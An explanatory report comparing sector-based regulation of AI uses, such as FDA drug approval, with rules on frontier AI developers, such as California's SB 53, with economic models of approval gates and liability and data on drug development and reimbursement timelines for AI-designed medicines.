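# Regulating AI by sector and regulating frontier AI developers: approval times, safety and trade-offs

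## What is the difference between regulating AI's uses and regulating its developers?

Governments can regulate how people use artificial intelligence, through the bodies that already oversee medicines, medical devices, vehicles and other fields. They can also regulate the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of what customers later do with those models. The balance between the two became a political issue in 2026, as AI began to contribute to new medicines and members of the US Congress drafted bills that would let a federal regulator block a dangerous model. One prominent position that year combined faster approval for applications with stricter oversight of developers. The alternatives were to tighten both, loosen both, or rely on only one.

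### One drug, two sets of rules

Divergence Labs, a biotechnology company, is looking for a new treatment for food allergies. In 2026 it worked with Anthropic, whose Claude models generated about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month. An antibody is a protein that binds to a chosen target, in this case immunoglobulin E, a molecule involved in allergic reactions. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* says that in early laboratory results, three designs could bind the molecule and 20 could detach it from immune cells. Three of those 20 appeared to outperform a standard medication in the detachment test. Divergence is one of six partners named in Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), and most of the work has not reached human trials.

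Suppose one of these antibodies becomes a candidate medicine. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires Anthropic, as the maker of the model, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. These duties don't depend on the allergy work, and Anthropic would owe the same ones if Divergence had used Claude only to write its advertisements.

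The antibody itself goes to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and many medical devices. The FDA will want to know what the antibody does in animals and then in people, and has little reason to ask whether a person or an AI came up with it. Singh (2026) points out in *AI in drug discovery* that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI leaves out early discovery and covers only AI that affects regulatory decisions. The FDA does have reason to examine a program that scores liver biopsies in a clinical trial, because the scores become part of the evidence. In December 2025, it qualified a tool of that kind, which assists pathologists.

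One company can be subject to both sets of rules. Anthropic has bought Mithril Medicine, which is developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, and expects that one drug candidate could enter human trials as early as late 2028. Anthropic would then have to follow California's rules for its model and the FDA's rules for the drug.

A precaution about an AI model can also delay a medicine years before the FDA sees an application. Skill at designing proteins helps people make medicines, but it could help people make biological weapons too. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that Claude had designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. The same post said that Anthropic was withholding protein design from general users of another of its models, Claude Fable 5, while it prepared an access programme for scientists.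 That decision affects which laboratories can use the strongest tools, though no drug regulator made it.

### The basic terms

Sector rules cover one field of use, such as medicines or road vehicles, whether or not AI is involved. Developer rules apply to the companies that build frontier models, however those models are later used. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

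"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually set a compute threshold, which is based on the number of floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic) used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The European Union presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25, a tenth of that figure, and its Commission can also designate models on other grounds. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says compute thresholds are appealing because a company can estimate the number before training starts and others can check it. The paper also warns that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so the number can become a poor measure of risk.

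A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The paper proposes replacing the model-by-model test as the main trigger with a test of the company, for instance whether it spends more than a set amount each year on AI research. California's SB 53 combines the two. Training a model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All of these rules regulate developers, because the duties fall on the company that makes the model.

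An approval gate requires a regulator's permission before anyone may sell or release a product. Post-market oversight covers monitoring, recalls, withdrawals and liability for harm once the product is in use. A duty to publish information before release fits neither category. Under SB 53, a developer must post its report before or at release, but no official has to read or approve it.

### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

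A model passes through roughly five stages before it reaches a patient or a driver, and legislators can regulate any stage.

SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run, so the company has legal duties before the model exists. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building a model.

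Developers also use new models internally, for their own coding and research, before any customer has access. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

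The developer then releases the model, letting outsiders use it or build on it. Under SB 53, giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing does not count as release.

Then another company builds a product with the model, such as a diagnostic tool or, as at Divergence, a set of candidate drugs. Sector rules usually start to matter at this stage, and they still apply in the last one, when a doctor prescribes the medicine or a passenger gets into the car. By then the model's developer may know nothing about the product, and the sector regulator may have no information about how the developer trained the model.

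### How a drug gets to market

Medicines have the best-known approval process, and much of the argument about AI draws on it. The steps in the United States are as follows.

1. Researchers find a molecule that acts on a disease target and test it in the laboratory and in animals. These studies are usually small, but Biotility, a University of Florida training programme, notes that they must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. The Divergence antibodies are at this step.

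2. The company files an investigational new drug application (IND). FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, lists the contents: animal data, manufacturing information, plans for the trials, and results from any earlier use in people. The FDA has 30 days to review it. It can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, for example because volunteers would face unreasonable risk. FDA material on drug review adds that a local institutional review board must examine the trial too.

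3. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Its purpose is to find out how much of the drug the body can tolerate and what the immediate side effects are.

4. Phase 2 moves to patients, up to several hundred of them. Researchers look for signs that the drug works, gather more safety data, and use both to design the next trial. A Phase 2 trial is too small to settle whether the drug is beneficial.

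5. Phase 3 is meant to settle that. It enrols 300 to 3,000 patients and tests whether the drug helps a specific population. Because the trials are larger and longer, they also have a better chance of exposing rare or slow side effects.

6. The company submits a marketing application with all of its evidence. FDA reviewers weigh benefits against risks for the proposed use, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug.

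7. Insurers and public health systems then decide whether to pay, and how much. This is reimbursement. It lies outside the FDA's control, and an approved drug that nobody will pay for reaches few patients.

The whole sequence takes years, most of them in human trials. A drug developer needs an IND to test the drug on people and, much later, approval to sell it. Oversight continues after approval through Phase 4 studies, which follow several thousand patients because even a large trial can miss a rare harm.

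### How three jurisdictions divide the work

In the United States, sector regulators hold most of the legal authority over AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) urged Congress to rely on existing bodies with expertise in their subjects and not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. No federal statute regulates frontier developers as such, but some states have acted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists California, New York and Illinois among the states that have approved frontier bills. Federal oversight of frontier developers relies largely on agreements. CAISI has arrangements with five companies to test models before release, and six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set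 of voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. President Trump has encouraged what AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) calls "self-policing". Even without a frontier statute, the government used an export control directive in June to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

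The European Union regulates both uses and models in one law, the AI Act. In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment described four tiers of use in the draft act: a few banned outright, "high-risk" ones with duties before and after they reach the market, some with only transparency duties, and a large remainder with voluntary measures. The final act also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". CSIS judges that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. Medicines are still regulated under medicines law, with the European Medicines Agency assessing each drug and the Commission authorising it.

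The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators to oversee AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides on medicines, and other regulators apply their own laws to AI in their fields, guided by common principles the government set out in 2023. Britain has no statute aimed at frontier developers, but its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation. This resembles the US federal arrangement, except that Britain has no equivalent of US state laws.

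### Two distinctions that often blur

People debating AI regulation often confuse the question of whom a rule binds with the question of when it applies. Rules on uses are not always lighter than rules on developers, although their supporters often present them that way. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. Rules on developers don't necessarily involve licensing, although their critics often picture a licensing office. The table separates the two questions.

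| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on a use | The FDA must approve a new medicine before sale | US regulators can order recalls of cars with safety defects |
| Rules on a developer | The proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release | SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents |

Medicines and cars show how far sector rules can differ. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acts mostly afterwards, through defect investigations and recalls. European authorities, by contrast, approve each type of vehicle before sale.

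Rules for developers also range from incident reporting to licensing. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and lets it release models without anyone's permission. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that the voluntary arrangements may already work somewhat like an approval requirement. The SAFE AI Act would combine testing before release with developer liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act has become law.

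The point of release is also less clear-cut for a model than for a medicine. A drug company may not test a new compound on people without an investigational new drug application (IND), even in a private trial. A frontier developer in California may use a new model internally for months, on real work, without permission, though it has reporting duties. An approval requirement that applied only at release would leave that internal use to other rules. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

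## When is it worth making a product wait for approval?

A regulator that approves products can make two kinds of error. Wrongful approval is letting through a product that does more harm than good. Wrongful delay is keeping a good product from people who need it, either by taking a long time to decide or by rejecting it. Asking for more evidence usually reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful delay.

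Harm from approving a bad drug is easier to notice than harm from delaying a good one. A patient hurt by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, and a journalist can find out who signed the approval. When a patient dies while a good drug is under review, people attribute the death to the disease. Statisticians may later estimate how many people the drug would have saved that year, but they can't identify them. Victims are even harder to find when a company drops a product because of the cost of trials, since nobody learns whether it worked. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more study, even when approving the drug would save more lives.

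In economic models, an agency's mandate can also make it too cautious. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a regulator that cares more about consumers than about company profits, as the law requires of many agencies. That regulator investigates and bans more than it would if it counted everyone's gains equally. They think bans on genetically modified organisms and the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners blocked valuable products. Their other examples, keeping thalidomide off the US market and phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, prevented severe harm.

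### A worked example

Suppose a new product has ten useful years ahead of it. It has an 80% chance of being good and yielding 10 units of benefit a year, and a 20% chance of being bad and doing 30 units of harm a year. A one-year test would show whether it is good or bad. The test uses up one of the ten years, and we assume for now that it has no other drawback.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
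|---|---|---|
| Test for a year, then release only if good | 0.8 × 90 | 72 |
| Release now; regulators spot and stop any harm after one year | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 | 74 |
| Release now; regulators spot and stop any harm after two years | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 | 68 |
| Release now; a bad product causes a one-off loss of 500 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 | −20 |

Each year of waiting lowers the value by 8 units on average, and each year of unnoticed harm lowers it by 6. A one-year gate is therefore worthwhile if harm would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 16 months. If the test takes three years, the value of the gate falls to 56, and it is better than immediate release only if harm would go unnoticed for more than four years. A slow gate can still be right for a drug that causes cancer a decade later, but if harm shows at once, even a fast gate can be wrong.

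In the last row, withdrawing the product comes too late to help, so even a permanent ban, which is worth zero, is better than releasing it untested. For an irreversible loss of 500, the gate is worth having if the chance of a bad product is above about 2%, compared with about 14% for harm that regulators stop after two years.

Real tests make mistakes, and how much that matters depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If the test misses half of the bad products and each of them does harm for two years, requiring approval is worth 66, slightly less than releasing the product untested and catching the harm after two years. But if the danger is the one-off loss of 500, requiring approval with the same test still raises the expected value from −20 to 22.

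### Who would run the test?

In the example, somebody runs the test, but without an approval gate the company might not. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a company that earns the same from a product whether it is good or bad, because buyers can't tell. Left alone, that company would do no testing, launch at once and never withdraw the product. A gate requires it to produce evidence before it can sell. Doctors can also use the trial results to choose a dose or decide which patients to treat.

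This argument is weaker where buyers can judge a product's risks for themselves, which few patients can do with a medicine. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that if customers can see how risky each company's product is, companies take the right amount of care even without the threat of lawsuits, because a dangerous product sells for less.

Regulators can also get companies to test without requiring approval before launch. In Henry and colleagues' model, the power to withdraw products is enough to make a company test a doubtful one, because a product launched on the brink of withdrawal earns almost nothing. But a company that is already confident in its product may launch without testing.

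Figueroa and colleagues are more pessimistic about oversight that starts after launch. In their model, a company can spend some of its resources looking for harm, but this lowers its chance of finishing the product. If the regulator would allow a product of unknown risk, finding harm brings the company only fines. If the regulator would ban it, proof of the exact harm could save the product, but the fines that make the regulator act efficiently then take all the profit. The company therefore doesn't look for harm in either case unless lawmakers accept some inefficient decisions, for instance by limiting the fines. Figueroa and colleagues assume that no regulator can investigate before launch, so they don't compare this kind of oversight with requiring approval first.

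### Why lawsuits may not be enough

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would want to test a risky product without being told to. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares the threat of liability with safety rules. In the model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the total expected cost to society. Companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry.

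The regulator therefore has to set a single standard, and the best one suits a company of average risk. Under that standard, safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Liability lets each company respond to its own risk, but a company can't pay more than its assets, y, and victims sue only with probability q. The company therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is below one, or y is below h, the company takes too little care.

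Shavell found that liability alone is best when victims always sue and companies can always pay. When suits are rare enough or assets small enough, regulation alone does as well as using both. Between these cases, using both is best, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of damages leads riskier companies to take more care than the standard requires. The standard is similar to an approval requirement in that a company must meet it before operating. But the model leaves out learning over time, so it can't show how long a product should wait.

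Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the harm it does. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm's expected payment is only $1,000. Large firms can be in the same position if their products could do enough damage.

The same thing can happen in the worked example with the product that might cause a loss of 500. Suppose its maker collects all the benefits. If the maker could pay for the whole loss, it would test, since testing is worth 72 and launching untested is worth −20. But if it has assets of only 30, it can't lose more than that. Launching untested is then worth 80 − 0.2 × 30 = 74 to the company, so it skips the test. Any maker with assets below 40 would do the same, even if a court doubled the damages.

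Shavell goes through several remedies:

- Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see what precautions a company takes and price the policy accordingly. If it can't, the insured company may take even less care.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out companies that couldn't pay, including some whose products would be worth the risk.
- A tax equal to the expected harm is affordable for the polluting firm, at $10,000, but somebody has to estimate that harm in advance.
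- Direct regulation doesn't depend on the company's wealth, though regulators may know too little about the risk or the cost of reducing it.

Like other forms of direct regulation, an approval requirement stops a poor company as effectively as a rich one, but only if the test can find the problem.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

In Shavell's model, companies know their own risks. In Henry and colleagues' model, nobody knows at first whether a product is good, and evidence arrives gradually. It comes from tests that the company pays for before launch, and from use after launch. Evidence from use has no testing cost, but a bad product does harm while that evidence accumulates.

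An ideal decision-maker would use three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good. It would abandon testing if the probability fell to a low level and launch if it rose to a high one. After launch, it would withdraw the product if the probability fell to a third level, between the other two. The company makes different choices because it doesn't suffer all the harm of a bad product or receive all the benefit of a good one.

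The best mix of rules depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of it, making the company pay for all harm is enough. If a modest share goes to others, regulators should set approval and withdrawal at the ideal cut-offs and impose some liability so that companies don't test poor candidates for too long. If the share is large, the proposal is to remove liability and make approval easier than the ideal cut-off.

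Leniency helps there because companies might otherwise give up. Suppose the maker in the worked example keeps only a tenth of the benefit, and the test costs 8 units. It expects to earn only 7.2 after passing through the gate, so it drops the product. Society loses a benefit of 64, net of the test's cost. This kind of wrongful delay is the hardest to see because the regulator never receives an application.

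The authors use their model to explain why industries differ. They report that a drug takes an average of twelve years to go from preclinical testing to FDA approval, whereas US authorities cleared the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Aircraft makers face a serious threat of lawsuits after a crash, while drug makers seldom pay damages unless they withheld information. They argue that a good drug benefits society well beyond its maker's profit, so liability should matter less for drugs.

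However, the model fits actual practice only loosely. Under the model, products like drugs should get lenient approval, yet the authors describe US drug approval as lengthy and stringent. They suggest that research subsidies may explain this, since a government that pays for testing has less need to encourage it with lenient approval. (Whether stricter review makes medicines safer in practice is an empirical question.) The model also assumes a regulator that maximises social welfare, which leaves out officials who fear blame and agencies that have grown too close to their industries.

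### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A technology such as AI can enter many fields at once, and some may find it hard to go back. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt such a technology. In their model, the technology raises growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more capable.

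Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors can safely join. One calculation uses a 20% chance of disaster, double the median risk of existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because a disaster would do more damage, and because most of the benefit then lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. These figures illustrate how the mechanism works and shouldn't be read as a timetable.

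The order in which sectors adopt the technology also matters. Those where a disaster would do little damage should go first, but companies may choose otherwise. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on using the technology would slow adoption everywhere without changing the order. Taxes set sector by sector could produce the ideal adoption path, if the government knew enough to set them. A cruder option is to use sector rules to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while leaving other sectors free to use it.

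All of this depends on how society learns about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives over time at the same rate, however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning". The paper contrasts it with "learning by doing", in which harm shows up only through use, and wider use makes it more likely to be discovered.

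A regulator can be right to allow a release that it expects to cause a loss at first, if only use can show whether the product is bad. Suppose that the chance of a bad product in the worked example is instead 30%, and that only the first two years count. Releasing the product this year loses 2 units on average. If a laboratory could find out within the year whether the product is bad, waiting would be better, because it loses nothing this year and gains 7 on average next year. If only use can show this, the regulator would learn nothing by waiting. It would face the same expected loss next year, and the product would never launch. Releasing it now loses 2 this year but gains 7 next year, when a bad product would be gone, for a total gain of 5.

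Gans reaches a more cautious conclusion when adoption can't be reversed. In this example, a bad product would keep doing harm in the second year, and the total would fall to −4. Partial release can still make sense at slightly better odds. If the chance of a bad product were 26%, the best choice in a model like his would be to release the product to a little under half of the market. That would give a fair chance of detecting any harm while limiting how much of it was irreversible.

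The two papers agree that irreversibility is a reason for care, but disagree about what society learns by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might help with learning, but say it might also increase the risk. Gans accepts that screening before release works for drugs, medical treatments and buildings, but doubts that it works as well for a social media algorithm or an AI tutor, whose effects depend on how people change their behaviour. His argument holds only if society can withstand the first mistake. If the possible loss is 500, learning by doing would mean that society discovers the danger only after suffering that loss.

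Even when a product's effects become clear only through use, a regulator may not want to keep every decision open. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities, such as company mergers, whose effects become clear only after they begin and which are costly to undo. It finds that in some circumstances the regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider its decision.

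Clinical trials fall between the two kinds of learning. In a Phase 3 trial, real patients use the drug, but usually far fewer than would take it once it was on sale, and researchers monitor them for harm. A trial can work at that scale because a drug's effect on one patient seldom depends on how many others take it. A trial of an AI tutor in a few schools would show how it affects those pupils, but it would reveal much less about how exams or the value of a qualification would change once every pupil had an AI tutor.

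## What takes the time before an AI-designed drug reaches patients?

Testing in people takes longer than any other stage of drug development. The FDA typically reviews the application in under a year, and US insurers then take about as long to start paying for the drug. AI has mainly shortened the laboratory work that comes before human testing.

### The timeline in four countries

Hediger and colleagues, writing in JAMA Health Forum in July 2026, followed new drugs approved between 2014 and 2024. They measured the time from the start of human testing until a payer agreed to cover the drug. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) gives these medians, in years:

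| Country | Drugs | Whole period | Approved January 2014 to August 2017 | Approved May 2021 to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 519 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.35 |
| France | 412 | 11.1 | 9.82 | 12.18 |
| Germany | 412 | 8.9 | 9.27 | 8.7 |
| Switzerland | 395 | 9.8 | 9.42 | 10.05 |

Human testing was the longest stage in all four countries. The small US increase could be due to chance, because the margins of error for the two periods overlap heavily. The increase in France is larger and comes mostly from slower reimbursement decisions. Each country's figure covers the drugs approved there, so the comparison between countries is rough.

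Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, studied 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 and found a median of 8.3 years from the first human study to approval. The median stayed stable over the decade, though individual drugs took from under five years to over 20. Hediger's team measured the time until reimbursement, so the wait for payers could account for most of the one-year difference between their 9.3 years and this 8.3.

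According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020 spent about 2.3 years in Phase 1, 3.6 in Phase 2 and 3.3 in Phase 3. The regulatory process took another 1.3 years, about an eighth of the 10.5-year total.

### The disease

Some of the time in trials is unavoidable. Researchers can tell within 16 weeks whether a pill clears psoriasis, but testing a drug for a lung disease that worsens slowly may require treating each patient for a year. Brown and colleagues found that antiviral drugs had shorter development times than other classes. They suggest that the smaller differences among the other classes may reflect how long a benefit takes to show and how many patients a trial needs to detect it.

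Drugs with orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases, took about 1.5 years longer than otherwise similar drugs, even though their trials are smaller. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because patients are hard to find, doctors may not know how the disease develops without treatment, and researchers sometimes have to devise a new way to measure improvement.

Recruiting can take years for more common conditions too. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that the company says it optimised using AI, in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, enrolment should finish in the first half of 2028, and the main results should follow in late 2028 or early 2029.

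### Hospitals and ethics boards

The FDA reviews an application to start human trials (an IND) in 30 days, about as long as the equivalent step takes in China and Australia. The trial still can't start until an ethics board approves it and the hospital signs a contract. These steps can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols, according to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the FDA's parent department, HHS.

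Some ethics boards wait for the investigational new drug application (IND) to take effect before reviewing the trial. If a trial has no federal funding, each hospital may conduct its own ethics review of the same trial. Negotiating a budget can take a couple of weeks or several months. The National Cancer Institute recommends that hospitals get a trial running within 90 days, but some data show delays of well over 160 days.

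Once a hospital is ready, it has to find patients. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70% were willing to join one. Doctors have little time to identify and refer patients, many hospitals offer no trials, and strict entry criteria exclude people who would otherwise take part.

In Australia, a trial can begin within 70 days of the company submitting its final protocol, the plan for the trial. China requires companies to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying. HHS uses these comparisons to argue that the United States is losing early trials to its competitors. The comparison with Australia probably overstates the typical gap, because it sets an American upper limit of 13 months against Australia's normal pace. HHS also acknowledges that one of China's fast routes, which lets individual researchers start trials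 of some advanced therapies, involves trade-offs in oversight and quality control.

### The company

A company can ask to meet the FDA before it files an IND. On average, 380 days pass between that request and the filing, with a range of almost 700 days. The wait for the meeting accounts for up to 60 of those days. Companies also spend time on animal studies and manufacturing data that a first trial doesn't need. For instance, some submit more than six months of data on how well the drug keeps in storage, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the length of the trial.

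HHS accepts that the FDA is partly to blame, because it hasn't made its requirements clear, so companies have had to guess. The FDA believes companies could save 6 to 12 months by supplying only what a first trial requires. Any saving would come before human testing starts, so it would not reduce the 9.3 years.

Companies can also slow their own trials. According to an HHS study, 45% of changes to trial protocols were at least somewhat avoidable. Hediger and colleagues think that outsourcing trials and running more of them in emerging markets may have lengthened human testing. In earlier research, international trials took a median of nine months longer than domestic ones.

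A company that knows a disease well can develop drugs for it much faster. Vertex took 1,043 days to get elexacaftor, a component of a cystic fibrosis treatment, from its application to begin human trials (IND) to approval. The company's earlier drugs for the disease had each spent more than 2,000 days in development.

Outside the United States, when a company applies can affect a drug's approval date more than how fast the regulator works. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas et al., 2026) tracked 241 drugs across five regulators. Median review times ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), with the FDA at 9.6 months. The median wait between a company's first application anywhere and its application to a given regulator ranged from zero at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia, though almost half of the Australian submission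 dates were missing.

Companies applied about six months earlier for drugs of moderate or high medical value than for drugs that added little to existing treatments. They also tended to apply earlier in larger markets. The study can't show what caused these patterns, but they are consistent with companies putting their most profitable applications first. In a statement from the Brown University School of Public Health (2026), Papanicolas contrasted this research with the common complaint that red tape abroad keeps new drugs from patients.

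That complaint is more justified for some cancer drugs. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that first received expedited approval from the FDA. For the drugs that the EMA also expedited, companies applied in Europe a median of 27 days after applying in the United States. The EMA took 419 days to review them, compared with 214 for the FDA, so most of the European delay came from the regulator's longer review.

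### The regulator

The FDA's review is short compared with the trials, unless the agency turns down the first application. In Brown's study, failing to win approval in the first round added 829 days to the review. Who is responsible for such a delay depends on whether the original evidence should have been enough. In November 2026, for example, the FDA declined to approve Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug ivonescimab because a Phase 3 trial had not shown that patients lived longer (BioSpace, *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*).

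The FDA also affects how long trials take, because it decides what they have to prove. Results for expedited pathways, legal routes that shorten the review or accept earlier evidence, show this effect. One pathway, priority review, lowers the FDA's target time for a decision from 10 months to 6. Brown and colleagues found that it shortened reviews by 103 days but had no clear effect on the total time from first human study to approval.

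Accelerated approval had a much larger effect. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement like tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Drugs with accelerated approval reached the market about three years sooner, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 4.5 years. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took only 984 days from its first human test to accelerated approval. Some of the three years may come from the drugs themselves, since a drug whose effects show early is well suited to this route.

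In Hediger's more recent data, expedited pathways as a group no longer save time in the United States. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets*, reported that drugs approved there between 2014 and 2017 took 8.93 years with at least one expedited pathway and 9.17 years without. Drugs approved between 2021 and 2024 took 9.35 years with an expedited pathway and 9.22 years without. Expedited drugs still reached patients sooner in the three European countries, but by a smaller margin than before.

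These results don't necessarily contradict Brown's. Hediger's team grouped all the expedited pathways together, so including drugs that had only priority review could hide time saved by accelerated approval. Brown and colleagues also adjusted for other differences between drugs, such as orphan status, whereas Hediger's team compared the two groups' unadjusted medians.

Cancer drugs are another sign that the evidence a regulator requires affects the timeline. They took a median of 7.9 years in the United States, compared with 9.3 for all drugs. Hediger and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the FDA's long practice of approving cancer drugs based on one main trial. The agency made one main trial its default for all drugs in February 2026.

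### The payer

A study by Glaus and colleagues looked at 290 drugs that the US, EU, English and Swiss regulators had all approved. After approval, US payers took a median of 9.2 months to start covering a drug, almost as long as the FDA's median review. Switzerland took 5.8 months and Germany 7.4, Medical Xpress (2024) reported, even though both countries formally assess a new drug's value and the United States does not. England and France took more than a year.

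### What AI has sped up

AI has so far saved time in the early stages of drug development. One example is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from choosing the target to refining the molecule took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

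Human testing of rentosertib has not been unusually fast. The drug entered Phase 1 in 2021, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years "under favorable conditions". That would bring human testing and review to eight or nine years, close to the 8.3-year median in Brown's study. Approval within three years looks unlikely, because the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

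The evidence for a Phase 3 trial comes from a small Phase 2a study, which gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of several doses for 12 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reported that the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This is promising, but the groups were too small to establish that the drug works. The Phase 3 trial aims to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks at 47 centres in China.

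### Has any AI-designed drug been approved?

As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics in 2022 for $4 billion upfront. Takeda says the FDA has given it priority review and plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027. Its two Phase 3 trials together enrolled 1,801 people, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. At 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo.

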